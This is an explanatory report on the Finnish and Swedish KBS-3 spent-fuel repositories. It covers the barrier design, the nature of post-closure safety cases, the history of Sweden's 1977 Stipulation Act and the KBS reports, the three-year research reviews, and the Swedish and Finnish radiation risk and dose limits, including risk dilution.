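# Stepwise safety cases and international peer review in the Finnish and Swedish nuclear waste programmes

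## What is being buried, and what is a safety case for it?

Finland and Sweden plan to dispose of the spent fuel from their nuclear power reactors by sealing it in copper canisters and burying them in clay, 400 to 500 metres down in crystalline bedrock. Both countries use a Swedish design called KBS-3, after *kärnbränslesäkerhet*, the Swedish word for nuclear fuel safety. A permanent underground facility of this kind is called a repository. Finland issued the world's first operating licence for one in October 2026, and Sweden has started surface work at its own site.

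The quantities are fairly small. Sweden expects to bury about 12,000 tonnes of fuel in some 6,000 canisters (Birgersson, *The barriers in the KBS-3 repository in Forsmark*, 2016). The Finnish licence covers 6,500 tonnes in about 3,300 canisters (World Nuclear News, *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository*, 2026). That is roughly two tonnes per canister in both countries.

Five organisations do most of the work and conduct most of the debate. SKB, a company owned by the Swedish nuclear power producers, must build the Swedish repository and prove it safe. Posiva, which belongs to the power companies TVO and Fortum, has the same job in Finland. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM) has reviewed SKB's work since 1 July 2008, when it took over from SKI, the nuclear safety authority, and SSI, the radiation protection authority. Finland's regulator is the Radiation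 and Nuclear Safety Authority (STUK). The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the OECD group of industrialised democracies, publishes guidance on repositories and sends teams of foreign experts to review a national programme when a government or authority asks.

### Spent fuel

Reactor fuel begins as natural uranium and becomes enormously more radioactive in the reactor. The operator removes it once its ability to sustain a chain reaction has dropped too far. By then, the radiation near the fuel would quickly kill an unprotected person, as Hedin (1997) explains in *Spent nuclear fuel*, SKB's booklet for lay readers.

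The fuel emits penetrating radiation that can injure people from outside the body, so it needs shielding for hundreds of years. It also contains radioactive substances that are dangerous mainly to someone who eats or inhales them. Caesium and strontium account for most of this internal hazard for the first few decades. After that, most of it comes from americium and plutonium, which last far longer.

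The fuel's radioactivity falls very fast at first and then very slowly. According to SKB's *The journey from radioactive to stable*, it falls by 90 per cent in the first week after the reactor shuts down, by 90 per cent of what remains during a year or more in the reactor's own pool, and by 90 per cent again over about 40 years of interim storage. Fuel therefore enters the repository with about a thousandth of the radioactivity it had at shutdown. It takes about 1,000 years to fall by another factor of a hundred, and until about year 30,000 to fall by a further factor of ten.

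The usual answer to when spent fuel becomes harmless is a comparison with natural uranium. SKB gives 100,000 years for the fuel to match the ore it was made from. IN2P3's *Activity decline*, a page from the French nuclear physics institute that draws on a Finnish regulator's study, gives about 200,000 years for a match with natural uranium. *Implicit Assumptions in Radiotoxicity Plots for High-Level Nuclear Waste* (Vogt and Frieß, 2025) points out that such comparisons depend on the reference level and the dose coefficients, and that the people who draw the plots usually leave these choices unstated. The 100,000-year figure is useful for comparison, but it does not mark when the fuel becomes harmless. Uranium ore is itself not harmless, and the calculations in *Beyond one million years* (2024) indicate that nobody could safely handle spent fuel, or leave it unprotected, even after a million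 years.

No institution can be counted on for anything like that long. The NEA, in *The Nature and Purpose of the Post-closure Safety Cases for Geological Repositories* (2013), advises against relying on monitoring after closure, because future societies may lack the interest or the means. Archives, land registers and warning markers are worth having, but the NEA says developers should not assume that these will keep intruders out for more than a few centuries.

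Hedin treats risk as a product of how toxic the material is and how easily it can reach anyone. Only time reduces the toxicity, so a repository has to make the material less likely to reach people. A tonne of fuel gives off about 30 million watts in a running reactor but only about 1,300 watts at the time of burial, roughly the output of a household radiator and far too little to drive a violent release. Americium and plutonium, which dominate the long-term toxicity, also barely dissolve in deep groundwater and do not move easily through clay and rock. The main threat is therefore a slow process in which water reaches the fuel, dissolves a little of it and carries it upwards.

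### The KBS-3 barriers, from the inside out

The fuel is the innermost barrier. It is a ceramic, like porcelain, and would release most of its radioactive content slowly even in direct contact with water.

The fuel assemblies sit in channels in a heavy iron insert, which strengthens the canister against the pressure of groundwater and swelling clay, and against sudden shifts in the rock. SKB's licence application specified cast iron, but the company has since decided to use carbon steel, which it finds simpler and more reliable to manufacture, according to SKB's *Technology development and optimisation for best available technology*. The design is still changing years after the government approved the method, and SSM is reviewing the documents on the new insert.

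A copper shell five centimetres thick surrounds the insert to resist corrosion. The finished canister is about 4.8 metres long and just over a metre across, and SKB gives its loaded weight as 25 to 27 tonnes. As long as the shell has no holes, no radioactive material gets out.

Each canister stands upright in a hole in the floor of a tunnel, surrounded by a thick layer of bentonite clay called the buffer. Bentonite swells when it takes up water, so it closes gaps, and once wet it lets almost no water flow through. Corrosive substances can then reach the copper only by diffusing slowly through the clay, and anything that leaked from a damaged canister would have to get out the same way. The clay also cushions the canister against small rock movements, keeps it from sinking and suppresses microbes.

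Groundwater would flow easily through the tunnels above the holes if SKB left them open, so SKB will fill them with compacted clay blocks and pellets to slow the water. *SSM's Evaluation of the Long-Term Safety of the Proposed Repository* (Strömberg and Dverstorp, 2014) describes this backfill.

The last barrier is the rock. At Forsmark, the Swedish site, it formed almost 1.9 billion years ago. Birgersson lists the properties that matter most: few water-bearing fractures at repository depth, oxygen-free groundwater of suitable salinity, and no ore that might attract mining. Depth also isolates the canisters from most events at the surface, including wars and, to a large degree, changes in climate. SKB will avoid placing canisters where long fractures cross the deposition holes, since a nearby earthquake could make such a fracture slip and damage a canister.

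Engineers give these parts two tasks in a fixed order. The first is containment, which means keeping everything inside the canister. The second is retardation, which means that if a canister fails, the fuel, clay and rock hold back what escapes while it decays. According to Hedin, the system still protects people if a single barrier is defective.

That is a fair description of the aim, but the barriers are not independent, so their odds of failure cannot simply be multiplied. Strömberg and Dverstorp, who both worked on the review at SSM, describe how one failure can lead to another. After a future ice age, very dilute water could wash the clay out of some deposition holes. Flowing groundwater would then reach the copper directly, and sulphide in the water could eventually corrode through the shell.

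### What a post-closure safety case is

A safety case gathers everything that supports a developer's claim that people will be safe from a closed repository, including calculations of how safe, even when nobody can be relied on to control it. This paraphrases the NEA's standard definition from 2004, which its *International Experiences in Safety Cases for Geological Repositories (INTESC)* (2009) repeats. Post-closure safety is separate from the safety of workers and neighbours while the facility is running, which needs its own demonstration.

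A safety assessment is narrower than a safety case. It analyses how the repository may evolve, what could escape and what dose people might receive. The safety case contains that assessment and adds the reasons for believing it: how the developer chose the site and design, how good the data are, what other evidence supports it, and which questions remain open. It ends with a statement of its authors' confidence, tied to a particular decision, and the audience then has to decide whether it shares that confidence.

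A reactor operator also writes a safety case, but the task is much easier. Staff can monitor, shut down and repair a reactor, and they can learn from what has gone wrong at others. Very little of this is possible with a repository. Swedish regulations call for an evaluation that extends to a million years after closure, so nobody who writes, reviews or approves the case will learn whether it was right.

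The numbers in a safety case come from computer models. The NEA acknowledges that these models cannot predict exactly how a repository will evolve and that they illustrate a range of possible performance. Nobody knows how people will live near Forsmark in 50,000 years, or what they will eat, so the NEA treats a calculated dose as an indicator of how well the repository works, not as a forecast of anyone's health.

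Tests supply the inputs. Researchers can corrode copper in a laboratory, load a canister until it collapses, and measure how radioactive substances move through rock underground. The difficulty is extrapolating from experiments that last some years to claims about hundreds of thousands. Some arguments, such as mass balance, avoid part of this extrapolation. If the surroundings can supply only a limited amount of a corrosive substance, that substance can consume only a limited amount of copper, however fast the reaction is.

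Safety cases also draw on natural analogues, which are materials or places that resemble part of a repository and are old enough to show how it changes over time. Examples are old beds of bentonite and uranium deposits that have stayed in place through geological ages. Analogues are persuasive because they do not depend on a model. However, they are a biased sample, since the deposits that dissolved are no longer there to count. In practice they play a supporting part. They take up about ten of the more than 800 pages in SKB's *Long-term safety for the final repository for spent nuclear fuel at Forsmark* (2011), the main report behind the Swedish licence application.

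A safety case has to state the remaining uncertainty openly. The developer can show that an unknown makes no difference, calculate its effect, or assume something worse than is likely. This last approach, called conservatism, is common and seems reassuring, but the NEA warns that readers may also take it as a sign of ignorance and advises developers to use it judiciously.

The small group that drafted the NEA's 2013 guidance included Allan Hedin of SKB, who also led the 2011 Swedish assessment. The implementers, the companies that have to prove safety, therefore helped describe what a good proof looks like. That does not make the guidance wrong, and few people know the subject as well as Hedin.

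### Deciding in steps

The NEA's 2008 leaflet *Stepwise Approach to the Long-Term Management of Radioactive Waste* describes developing a repository through a series of decisions over several decades, each of which people can adjust and, to some extent, reverse. Each approval commits the country only to the next step, such as investigating a site, digging tunnels or placing the first canisters. This approach replaced planners' earlier expectation that building a repository would be fairly straightforward and take about a generation.

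Before each major step, the implementer redoes the safety case with better data. An early version can rest on general assumptions about the type of rock. A case for a construction licence needs measurements from the site, and later versions include what the builders find underground. If the decision makers are not convinced, they can postpone the decision and ask for more research, or go back to another design or site. The NEA also lists removing canisters before closure as an option.

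SKB published full safety assessments in 1999 (SR 97), 2006 (SR-Can) and 2011 (SR-Site), followed by *Post-closure safety for the final repository for spent nuclear fuel at Forsmark* (2022), which it revised in December 2025. The main conclusion did not change between the last two assessments. SKB (2023) again found that a safe repository can be built at Forsmark, now with more data to support it. The conclusion may have stayed the same because the design is sound, or because SKB has invested decades in one answer. Readers cannot tell which from SKB's own documents, so outside review is useful here.

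The steps continue after a licence is granted. Posiva may not begin disposal until STUK has inspected the facility, and it must give STUK an updated justification of long-term safety within ten years of the licence. In Sweden, SKB may not excavate rock for the repository until SSM approves its preliminary safety report, according to *Aktuellt i slutförvarsfrågan* (2026), a bulletin from Östhammars kommun, the municipality where Forsmark lies.

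Such a process may be hard to reverse in practice. The 2008 leaflet acknowledges a tension between revisiting old decisions and "banking" progress. The 2013 document advises against lightly dropping a well-developed option for a less developed one, whose drawbacks may not yet be known. This advice is sensible, but it favours whichever design was developed first. KBS-3 appeared in 1983. In 2001 the Swedish government made it the planning premise for site investigations (SKB 2017, English text of the licence application), and every later step in Sweden has been a decision about KBS-3.

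| Year | Sweden | Finland |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Stipulations Act; KBS-1 report | |
| 1978 | KBS-2 report | |
| 1983 | KBS-3 report | Government sets a timetable for disposal |
| 1984 | Nuclear Activities Act; government finds KBS-3 essentially acceptable | |
| 1985 | Clab, the interim store for spent fuel, opens | |
| 1993–2000 | SKB studies eight municipalities | |
| 1995 | | Power companies found Posiva |
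| 1999 | SR 97 | |
| 2001 | Government makes KBS-3 the planning premise | Parliament ratifies the decision-in-principle for Olkiluoto |
| 2004 | | Posiva starts excavating at Olkiluoto |
| 2006 | SR-Can | |
| 2008 | SSM replaces SKI and SSI | |
| 2009 | SKB selects Forsmark | |
| 2011 | Licence applications, with SR-Site | |
| 2012 | NEA publishes its review of SKB's safety case | Construction licence application, with the TURVA-2012 safety case |
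| 2015 | | Construction licence |
| 2021 | | Operating licence application |
| 2022 | Government licence | STUK begins its review |
| 2024 | Environmental permit | Posiva begins a trial run |
| 2025 | Surface work begins; preliminary safety report goes to SSM | Trial run ends |
| 2026 | SSM's review continues | STUK's positive statement (August); operating licence (October) |

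## Why did Sweden tie reactor fuelling to proof of safe disposal, and what replaced that rule?

The Stipulation Act, which the Swedish Parliament passed in April 1977, barred the owner of a new reactor from loading fuel until it had shown how and where it could safely dispose of the waste. The power companies produced their first two disposal plans, KBS-1 and KBS-2, to meet that condition. In 1984 Parliament replaced the condition with a milder requirement that reactor owners carry out research on disposal and submit their plans for review every three years.

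### A government divided over nuclear power

Early Swedish planners saw spent fuel as a resource rather than waste. Their programme was partly military, and they valued the fuel from the Ågesta reactor outside Stockholm for its plutonium, according to *Model or Muddle?*, a critical history of Swedish waste policy up to 2014. Sweden gave up the idea of nuclear weapons at the end of the 1960s, and public concern about the environment grew. In 1972 the government set up a commission on radioactive waste. Its 1976 report proposed reprocessing the fuel to chemically separate the reusable uranium and plutonium, then burying the rest a few hundred metres down in rock with few or no fissures.

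In that year's election, the Centre Party, which opposed nuclear power and was led by Thorbjörn Fälldin, gained enough support to end more than 40 years of Social Democratic government. It took office with the Liberals and the Conservatives, who both favoured nuclear power. According to *"Solving" the High-level Waste Problem*, by the Swedish anti-nuclear campaign Folkkampanjen, the other two parties would accept the Centre Party only if it let the finished Barsebäck 2 reactor start, and it agreed in return for choosing the energy minister. It then wrote the Stipulation Act to prevent any further expansion of nuclear power.

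Six reactors were running when Parliament passed the Act, and two more, Ringhals 3 and Forsmark 1, were nearly complete. Construction of those two had begun in 1972 and 1973, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Sweden*, so the owners had presumably spent most of the money already. The Act therefore applied when a refusal to allow fuelling would cost them the most.

### What counted as proof

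The Act covered any reactor whose owner had not applied for final approval by October 1976, and it gave owners two ways to get permission. An owner could sign a reprocessing contract and show how to dispose of the highly radioactive waste left over, or show how to dispose of the fuel without reprocessing it. Either way, the owner had to demonstrate "how and where an absolutely safe final storage" could be achieved, in the English wording given in KBS's *Safe Handling and Storage of High Level Radioactive Waste* (1979), a summary by the power companies' own project.

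Folkkampanjen takes "absolutely safe" literally. It argues that nobody could build such a store, so a government that applied the Act faithfully would have refused every new reactor. *Swedish Nuclear Waste Efforts* (1981), an American report, describes how KBS instead read the phrase as a limit on radiation doses. KBS calculated that even under its most pessimistic assumptions, people living near a leaking repository would never receive more radiation from it than from natural sources, and it concluded that this satisfied the law.

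The commentary on the bill gives KBS some support. It called for proposals detailed enough to permit a safety evaluation, including the form of the waste, the design of the store and the means of transport. An evaluation involves judgement, and a literal demand for absolute safety would leave no room for that. The government also had final authority to interpret the phrase, and even Folkkampanjen concedes that ministers did not, strictly speaking, break the law when they eventually approved KBS-1.

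"Where" was also ambiguous. It could mean a chosen site, or only evidence that suitable rock existed somewhere in Sweden. KBS took the second view and stated that its geological surveys were not meant to find a site to propose. This reading saved years of work, but it meant the power companies had to prove a general claim about the bedrock from a small number of boreholes.

### KBS-1 and the "political boreholes"

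The four Swedish nuclear power utilities set up the KBS project in December 1976, in response to the bill and before Parliament had voted on it. The project delivered its first report on 7 December 1977.

KBS-1 followed the reprocessing route. A foreign plant would reprocess the fuel, melt the leftover waste into glass and return it to Sweden in steel cylinders, each holding the waste from one tonne of fuel. Thirteen reactors running for 30 years would produce about 9,000 cylinders. After about 30 years in an interim store, each cylinder would go into a canister of lead and titanium, and the canister into a hole in the floor of a tunnel 500 metres down. The fill around the canister would be nine parts quartz sand to one part bentonite.

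This layout resembles KBS-3, but its safety relied much less on the canister. KBS thought the canister would last longer than 1,000 years but cautiously assumed only 1,000 in its analysis. After that, safety depended on the fill, the rock and the slow dissolving of the glass, which took 3,000 years per millimetre according to tests. KBS had had less time to study the rock than any other part. The Geological Survey of Sweden investigated five sites in the field and chose three for further work, with test holes about 500 metres deep. In its geology volume, KBS acknowledged that it had not yet had time for a more fundamental analysis of the data.

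The State Power Board, which owned Ringhals 3, applied for permission to fuel it. The board submitted the KBS-1 report and contracts with the French company Cogema to reprocess Swedish fuel at La Hague (Johansson and Steen, *Radioactive Waste From Nuclear Power Plants*, 1978). The reactor already had its approvals under the older laws on atomic energy and radiation protection, so only the Stipulation Act still prevented fuelling. The owners of Forsmark 1 also relied on the KBS-1 report.

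Ministers sent KBS-1 to agencies in Sweden and abroad for review. Folkkampanjen counts 23 foreign bodies among them and reports severe criticism of almost every detail, above all of the claim that suitable bedrock existed. *Swedish Nuclear Waste Efforts* suggests nearly the opposite, that Swedish and foreign reviewers generally gave the KBS work strong support. Both could be true, since a reviewer can like a concept and still find the evidence for it weak. The energy minister also ordered a separate review from Johansson and Steen. Its Swedish edition, *Radioactive waste from nuclear power* (1978), recalculated the doses from a leaking repository using different assumptions from KBS.

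On 5 October 1978, the government refused permission because KBS had not shown that a large enough body of suitable rock was available. The planned repository needed about one square kilometre. The government accepted KBS's methods and conclusions in all other respects.

Hardly anyone took the announcement as a refusal. Folkkampanjen, which dates it to 29 September, writes that Liberal and Conservative politicians had secretly settled the terms with a member of the KBS project. The Conservative leader, Gösta Bohman, told reporters that the reactors were 99 per cent ready to start. Centre Party members across the country turned against their leaders. The coalition collapsed, and a Liberal minority government replaced it.

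Responsibility for the missing one per cent passed to SKI, the nuclear safety authority. SKI had no geologists of its own, so it appointed a group of eight to follow the extra drilling at Sternö, on the south coast. According to Folkkampanjen, seven of them concluded that the rock was unsuitable. A majority of SKI's board, most of whose members were politicians, nevertheless decided that KBS-1 met the requirements of the Act. The board approved a part of Sternö where nobody had drilled. The holes elsewhere, which critics called "political boreholes", had all hit fissures. *Model or Muddle?* explains that the untested part counted as free of them because no hole had found any there.

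Both of these accounts come from critics. The board's reason was that the rock should not be given too much weight as long as the other barriers worked. That argument is respectable, and the KBS-3 safety case relies on a version of it, but it is much more convincing for a thick copper canister than for one that its designers counted on for only 1,000 years.

The Liberal government approved KBS-1 in June 1979 and soon afterwards allowed the first of the waiting reactors to load fuel. By then the accident near Harrisburg in the United States had reopened the debate over nuclear power, and the Social Democrats had agreed to a referendum. The 1980 referendum led to a programme of 12 reactors, which Parliament decided to close by 2010. Forsmark 1 and Ringhals 3 joined the grid in June and September 1980.

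### KBS-2 and KBS-3

KBS published its second report, KBS-2, in June 1978, before the government had ruled on the first. KBS-2 described a plan for burying spent fuel without reprocessing it. The repository design was much the same, but the canister was now made of copper.

The government also sent KBS-2 abroad for review, but to far fewer bodies. Folkkampanjen says that only six of the 23 foreign bodies that had seen KBS-1 were sent KBS-2, and claims that the most forceful critics were not among them. It offers no direct evidence of the government's motive, and the list may have been shorter because the two reports had much in common. The choice of reviewers matters less because no minister ever used KBS-2 for a licensing decision.

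KBS-2 was still the more important of the two designs. Reprocessing was expensive compared with direct disposal, and the Ford and Carter administrations were urging other countries to abandon it because the separated plutonium could be used in weapons. By 1980, according to *Model or Muddle?*, neither the industry nor the government intended to reprocess Swedish fuel. Only about a year earlier, the government had approved KBS-1, which assumed reprocessing, as proof of safe disposal. Nobody was going to build the KBS-1 repository, but Folkkampanjen adds that the design was also used to justify fuelling Forsmark 2 and Ringhals 4, which joined the grid in 1981 and 1982, bringing the number of reactors started on that basis to four.

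The last two reactors, Forsmark 3 and Oskarshamn 3, were close to completion when the industry presented KBS-3 in May 1983. KBS-3 was a fuller version of KBS-2, with more geological data and a longer treatment of long-term safety. Opponents of nuclear power asked the government to bring back the reviewers it had dropped after KBS-1, but it shortened the list of reviewers again. The energy minister said the government already knew the earlier criticisms and would take them into account, but Folkkampanjen says that SKI, which prepared the basis for the decision, ignored those criticisms.

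One foreign review, by a new panel of the US National Academy of Sciences and its National Research Council, examined the new plan closely. The panel concentrated on the design of the canister and the repository, and on the calculations of how the fuel would dissolve and how the released substances would move through rock. NAS/NRC's *Review of the Swedish KBS-3 plan for final storage of spent nuclear fuel* found "reasonable assurance" that such a repository would not let radioactive substances escape at an unacceptable rate. This verdict is favourable but much more modest than "absolutely safe". It allows for some doubt and some leakage, and it leaves someone else to decide how much leakage is acceptable. The NEA's later definition of a safety case is closer to the American wording than to the Swedish law.

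The government gave permission to fuel both reactors in June 1984. By that time the Stipulation Act had gone.

### The 1984 Act and the three-year programme

The Social Democrats had returned to power in 1982. Their new law made the companies that run the reactors fully responsible for disposal, but no longer required them to prove anything before loading fuel.

*The Act on Nuclear Activities* (1984, since amended) requires each reactor owner to dispose of its waste safely and to pay for the research needed to do so. Every third year, the owners must jointly submit a research programme, which SKB writes for them. The programme must outline every measure that may be needed and describe in detail what the owners intend to do over at least the next six years. Because these periods overlap, reviewers normally see a piece of planned work at least twice, first when it is some years off and again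 when it is near.

The programme goes to the government or to an authority it appoints. For many years that authority was SKI, which sent the programme out for comment, wrote an evaluation and advised the government on its decision. SSM took over the work in 2008.

The government can respond by setting conditions for further research. An owner that ignores these conditions, or neglects the programme altogether, risks a fine. The government can revoke a reactor licence if the owner fails in its research duty, but only when there are also extraordinary safety reasons. An owner that gives up or loses its licence keeps its duties until all the waste is in a sealed repository, unless the authorities grant an exemption.

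Folkkampanjen called the new law meek and predicted that the regular reviews would become a formality. It had some grounds, since the government had just cut the list of reviewers twice. Repeating a request every three years was a slow way to influence SKB, but the later reviews were more than a formality. In a joint review of one of SKB's safety assessments, SKI and SSI wrote that SKI had stressed the importance of such assessments in every programme review since 1990. They singled out the government's decisions on the 1995 and 1998 programmes as particularly important for SKB.

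### The 2007 programme

SKB submitted its 2007 programme on 28 September of that year. It was unusually important because SKB planned to apply for a repository licence before the next programme was due. SKI sent it to about sixty authorities, universities, environmental organisations and other bodies, and forty replied.

SKI submitted its *Review Statement and Evaluation of the Swedish Nuclear Fuel and Waste Management Co's RD&D Programme 2007* to the government on 12 June 2008. SKI found that the reactor owners had met their legal duty and that KBS-3 still seemed the best planning assumption for spent fuel, but it also identified dozens of shortcomings.

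The sharpest criticism concerned the less radioactive waste from running and dismantling reactors, rather than spent fuel. SKB had not delivered the plans the government expected for this waste and had offered only "a vague reference to insufficient resources". SKI wanted the government to order supplementary reports by 31 March 2009. It proposed a full review of them by the end of September, so that SKB could use the comments in its 2010 programme.

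On spent fuel, SKI was worried about the licence application. SKB had told it to expect one in the first half of 2010, and SKI doubted that the company could finish the necessary investigations in the time left. It wanted SKB to:

- explain the criteria for choosing between the two candidate sites, Forsmark and Laxemar, and describe the rejected site well enough for the authorities to make their own comparison;
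- show that it understood how flowing water might erode the clay buffer;
- correct the weaknesses in method that SKI and SSI had found when they reviewed SR-Can;
- provide better material for comparing KBS-3 with disposal in very deep boreholes;
- study, by experiment and by calculation, whether copper corrodes in water that contains no oxygen.

SKI proposed a recommendation, rather than a government order, that SKB use its regular consultations with the authorities to explain how it would deal with the open questions. So the only demand with a deadline concerned the less dangerous waste, even though the open questions mattered most for the repository. SKI may have seen no need to force the matter earlier because SKB would soon have to defend its answers in a licence application.

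The Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste, which independently advises the government, reviewed the same programme in parallel. In *Final Disposal of Nuclear Waste* (2008), the Council reached the same formal verdict as SKI, that SKB had met the legal requirements. It too thought that much research remained before SKB could submit a complete application. The Council was concerned by how few successful measurements of rock stress SKB had made at repository depth in Forsmark, and it wanted a full safety assessment of each candidate site before SKB chose between them.

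SKB chose Forsmark the following year. It applied in March 2011, about a year later than it had told SKI it would. It based the application on one full assessment of Forsmark, SR-Site, although the Council had asked for two assessments.

Some other questions stayed open much longer. In 2008 the Council wrote that SKB must improve the casting of the canister's iron insert or use another material. SKB switched to carbon steel only after applying for the licence. The question of copper in oxygen-free water was also in dispute well after the application. *Model or Muddle?* found it unresolved in June 2014, six years after SKI had asked for experiments.

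### One verdict or many

The Stipulation Act got the work started. The utilities formed KBS because of the bill and had a first design within a year. By 1983 they had the design that both countries now use. A general duty to do research probably would not have moved them so quickly, since spent fuel had been accumulating for years without any such plan.

The Act was a poor test of safety, though, because everything depended on a single answer. A no would leave two finished reactors idle and, as it turned out, bring down a government. Ministers dealt with this by accepting nearly all of KBS-1 and leaving one question open. SKI's board then answered that question, against the advice of most of its own geologists if Folkkampanjen's account is right. It is impossible to know whether the board would have decided differently with less at stake, but its decision was about a patch of untested rock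 that a little more drilling could have tested.

Much of the trouble arose because owners did not have to prove safe disposal until they were ready to fuel a reactor. A refusal before construction would have cost far less. Requiring proof at that earlier stage could not have helped with Ringhals 3 or Forsmark 1, which were already under construction when the Centre Party took office, but it could have applied to Forsmark 3 and Oskarshamn 3, where construction began in 1979 and 1980.

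The three-year review has made it easier for reviewers to be candid. In 2008 SKI could pass the programme and criticise it at length in the same document, because no reactor's fuelling depended on the result. Under the Stipulation Act, a reviewer with the same criticisms would have had to decide whether they justified a refusal. The wide consultation is probably also easier to sustain when a critical reply does not threaten anyone's investment.

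The weakness is that candid reviews do not oblige SKB to do very much. *Model or Muddle?* argues that the government could only ask for additional work, and that nobody would judge gaps in the research until SKB applied for a licence. This understates the legal powers, which include binding conditions and fines, but it is a fairly accurate description of how SKI handled the spent fuel questions in 2008. Each review also confirmed KBS-3 as the planning assumption for another three years, which added to its head start over any alternative.

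A three-year review therefore needs to end in a binding decision. Sweden still has one for the repository, which needs a licence, but no longer has one for producing the waste. The government allowed the last two reactors to start in June 1984 and did not license a repository until 2022. The reactors kept producing spent fuel during those 38 years, and by 2014 the interim store at Oskarshamn held 5,740 tonnes. That fuel would still have needed disposal whatever the reviewers had concluded about KBS-3.

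## How much radiation may reach people, and over what time?

Sweden limits the annual risk of harm from a closed repository to one in a million for the people most at risk. Finland sets a maximum radiation dose for at least the first several thousand years. After that, it limits how much of each radioactive substance may escape into the living environment. A new Finnish law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, will replace these escape limits with dose limits.

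Sweden was late to set numbers like these. The Stipulation Act required "absolutely safe" storage without giving a figure. Jensen and Larsson, in *Radiation Protection Bases for Regulating Radioactive Waste Repositories*, describe the Swedish requirements of the 1980s as unspecific. In the 1990s, they write, most countries adopted expected dose or risk as the single dominant measure. Sweden did so in SSI's *The Swedish Radiation Protection Institute's Regulations concerning the Protection of Human Health* (1998), and SSM reissued the rules when it took over from SSI.

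### One in a million

The current version is SSM's *The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's Regulations and General Advice Concerning the Protection* (2009). It limits the annual risk of harm to a representative person in the most exposed group, where harm includes fatal and non-fatal cancer and hereditary effects. If a thousand people each faced the maximum permitted risk, there would be one case of such harm every thousand years on average. SKB compared the risk calculated in SR-Site with this limit.

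To turn the risk into a dose, SSM uses a factor from the International Commission on Radiological Protection's 1990 recommendations, 7.3 per cent per sievert. The sievert is the unit of radiation dose, weighted for its effect on the body. The calculation treats risk as proportional to dose, so the yearly dose that carries a one-in-a-million risk is:

0.000001 ÷ 0.073 per sievert = 0.0000137 sieverts

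The Swedish limit corresponds to about 14 microsieverts a year. Natural sources such as radon, rock and cosmic rays give the average person worldwide about 2,400 microsieverts a year, so the limit equals roughly two days of natural background radiation.

The conversion assumes the person is certain to receive the dose. If the chance is only one in ten, a dose of 140 microsieverts a year carries the same risk.

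The average risk in a group must stay below one in a million if a release would reach many people, for example through a large lake. If it would reach only a few, for example through a drilled well, SSM accepts a highest individual risk of one in 100,000, which corresponds to about 140 microsieverts a year. A family drinking from its own well above the repository could therefore receive ten times the dose usually quoted as the Swedish limit.

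### From a thousand years to a million

The Swedish limit applies indefinitely, but SSM expects less rigorous proof for later periods. The binding regulations set one time boundary, at 1,000 years after closure. SSM's general advice on how to comply adds two more, at about 100,000 years and at one million years.

SSM thinks a risk analysis can be highly credible for the first 1,000 years, even about climate and living conditions. It wants SKB to use measured data and to describe in detail how the repository will heat up, take in water and settle chemically, and how the land above it will rise. Almost nothing should escape from a KBS-3 repository during this period. SSM also requires a separate calculation in which one or more important barriers fail during these 1,000 years, to show how much protection each barrier provides, regardless of how likely such a failure is.

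The next period runs to about 100,000 years, long enough to include a full glacial cycle. SKB must still calculate the risk separately for each future climate it considers and compare each result with the limit, so it cannot offset a dangerous climate with a mild one. SSM also asks for evidence that depends less on assumptions about people, such as the condition of the barriers and the concentrations of radioactive substances in the environment.

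Beyond 100,000 years, SKB may model the future as a series of identical glacial cycles. SSM considers a strict comparison with the risk limit "not meaningful" over such long times. If the calculated risk exceeds the limit, SKB has to explain why and describe what might improve the repository, but the result is no longer an automatic failure. The analysis needs to continue only while it gives useful information about possible improvements, and for one million years at most.

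This loosening is reasonable, since it would be odd to reject a repository because of an assumption about what people will eat in the year 400,000. But it means that nobody has to show compliance with the one-in-a-million limit for a million years, although a quick reading of the rules might suggest otherwise.

### Why a low calculated risk is not enough

In *SKI's and SSI's review of SKB's safety report SR-Can*, Dverstorp and Strömberg (2008) call the risk criterion "a blunt tool for more remote periods". For those periods, they want SKB to judge sites and materials by more direct measures, such as how many canisters break or how much leaks out.

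Suppose two canisters would fail within 100,000 years in one repository design and twenty in another. If a large lake dilutes whatever escapes, the calculated risk may be well below one in a million for both designs. If SKB assumes a lake ten times larger, the calculated risk falls about tenfold, although the repository is no better. The risk figure may therefore depend more on the lake than on the canisters.

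For this reason Swedish law also requires optimisation and best available technique. Optimisation means keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and social factors into account, and SKB must judge it by calculated risk. Best available technique means using the most effective measure available to limit releases and their harm, unless the cost is unreasonable. It applies to choosing the site as well as to designing, building and operating the repository. SSM gives best available technique more weight where the calculated risks are very uncertain, and gives it priority if the two requirements conflict. Under this rule SKB would have to choose the design that loses two canisters, unless it could show that the extra cost was unreasonable.

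Both requirements date from the 1998 regulations, so they were not a response to SR-Can. SSM weakens them by not putting a number on what counts as an unreasonable cost. SKB also has to compare its technique with others to show that it is the best, but it knows far more about KBS-3 than about any alternative. In 2008, SKI asked for better material on very deep boreholes, partly because of this gap.

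### Risk dilution

Averaging can make a serious event look harmless. Suppose an earthquake is certain to break some canisters in the next 100,000 years and is equally likely to happen in any year. For 1,000 years afterwards, people nearby receive 1 millisievert (1,000 microsieverts) a year. Their annual risk is 0.001 × 0.073, or 73 in a million, which is 73 times the Swedish limit.

However, any given year has only about a 1 per cent chance of falling within those 1,000 years. Multiplying 73 in a million by 1 per cent gives 0.73 in a million, so the repository passes.

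This effect is called risk dilution. Perversely, if SKB knew less about when the earthquake would come and spread its possible timing over a million years instead of 100,000, the calculated risk would fall by another factor of ten.

The smaller, averaged figure correctly measures the risk to each generation, because nobody can tell in advance which generations will be unlucky. But the average does not show that, in this example, some 40 generations are certain to live with 73 times the limit.

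SSM addresses this with an extra calculation for the people who live after the event and suffer its worst effects. SKB multiplies their risk by the probability that the event has happened by a given date. In the example, that probability is 10 per cent by year 10,000, which gives a risk of 7.3 in a million, and 100 per cent by year 100,000, which gives the full 73 in a million. SSM wants SKB to report these figures alongside the ordinary average and compare both with the limit, but it gives no rule for cases where one passes and the other fails.

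### Finland's two limits

Finland's current rules are in STUK's *Guide YVL D.5 Disposal of Nuclear Waste*, which took effect in April 2018. The dose to a representative person must stay below 0.1 millisieverts a year for as long as people's exposure can be assessed reliably, and for at least several millennia. This person lives in a self-sufficient family or small village near the repository, with a small lake and a shallow well. For larger groups around a big lake or on the coast, the highest acceptable dose is between 1 and 10 per cent of that limit.

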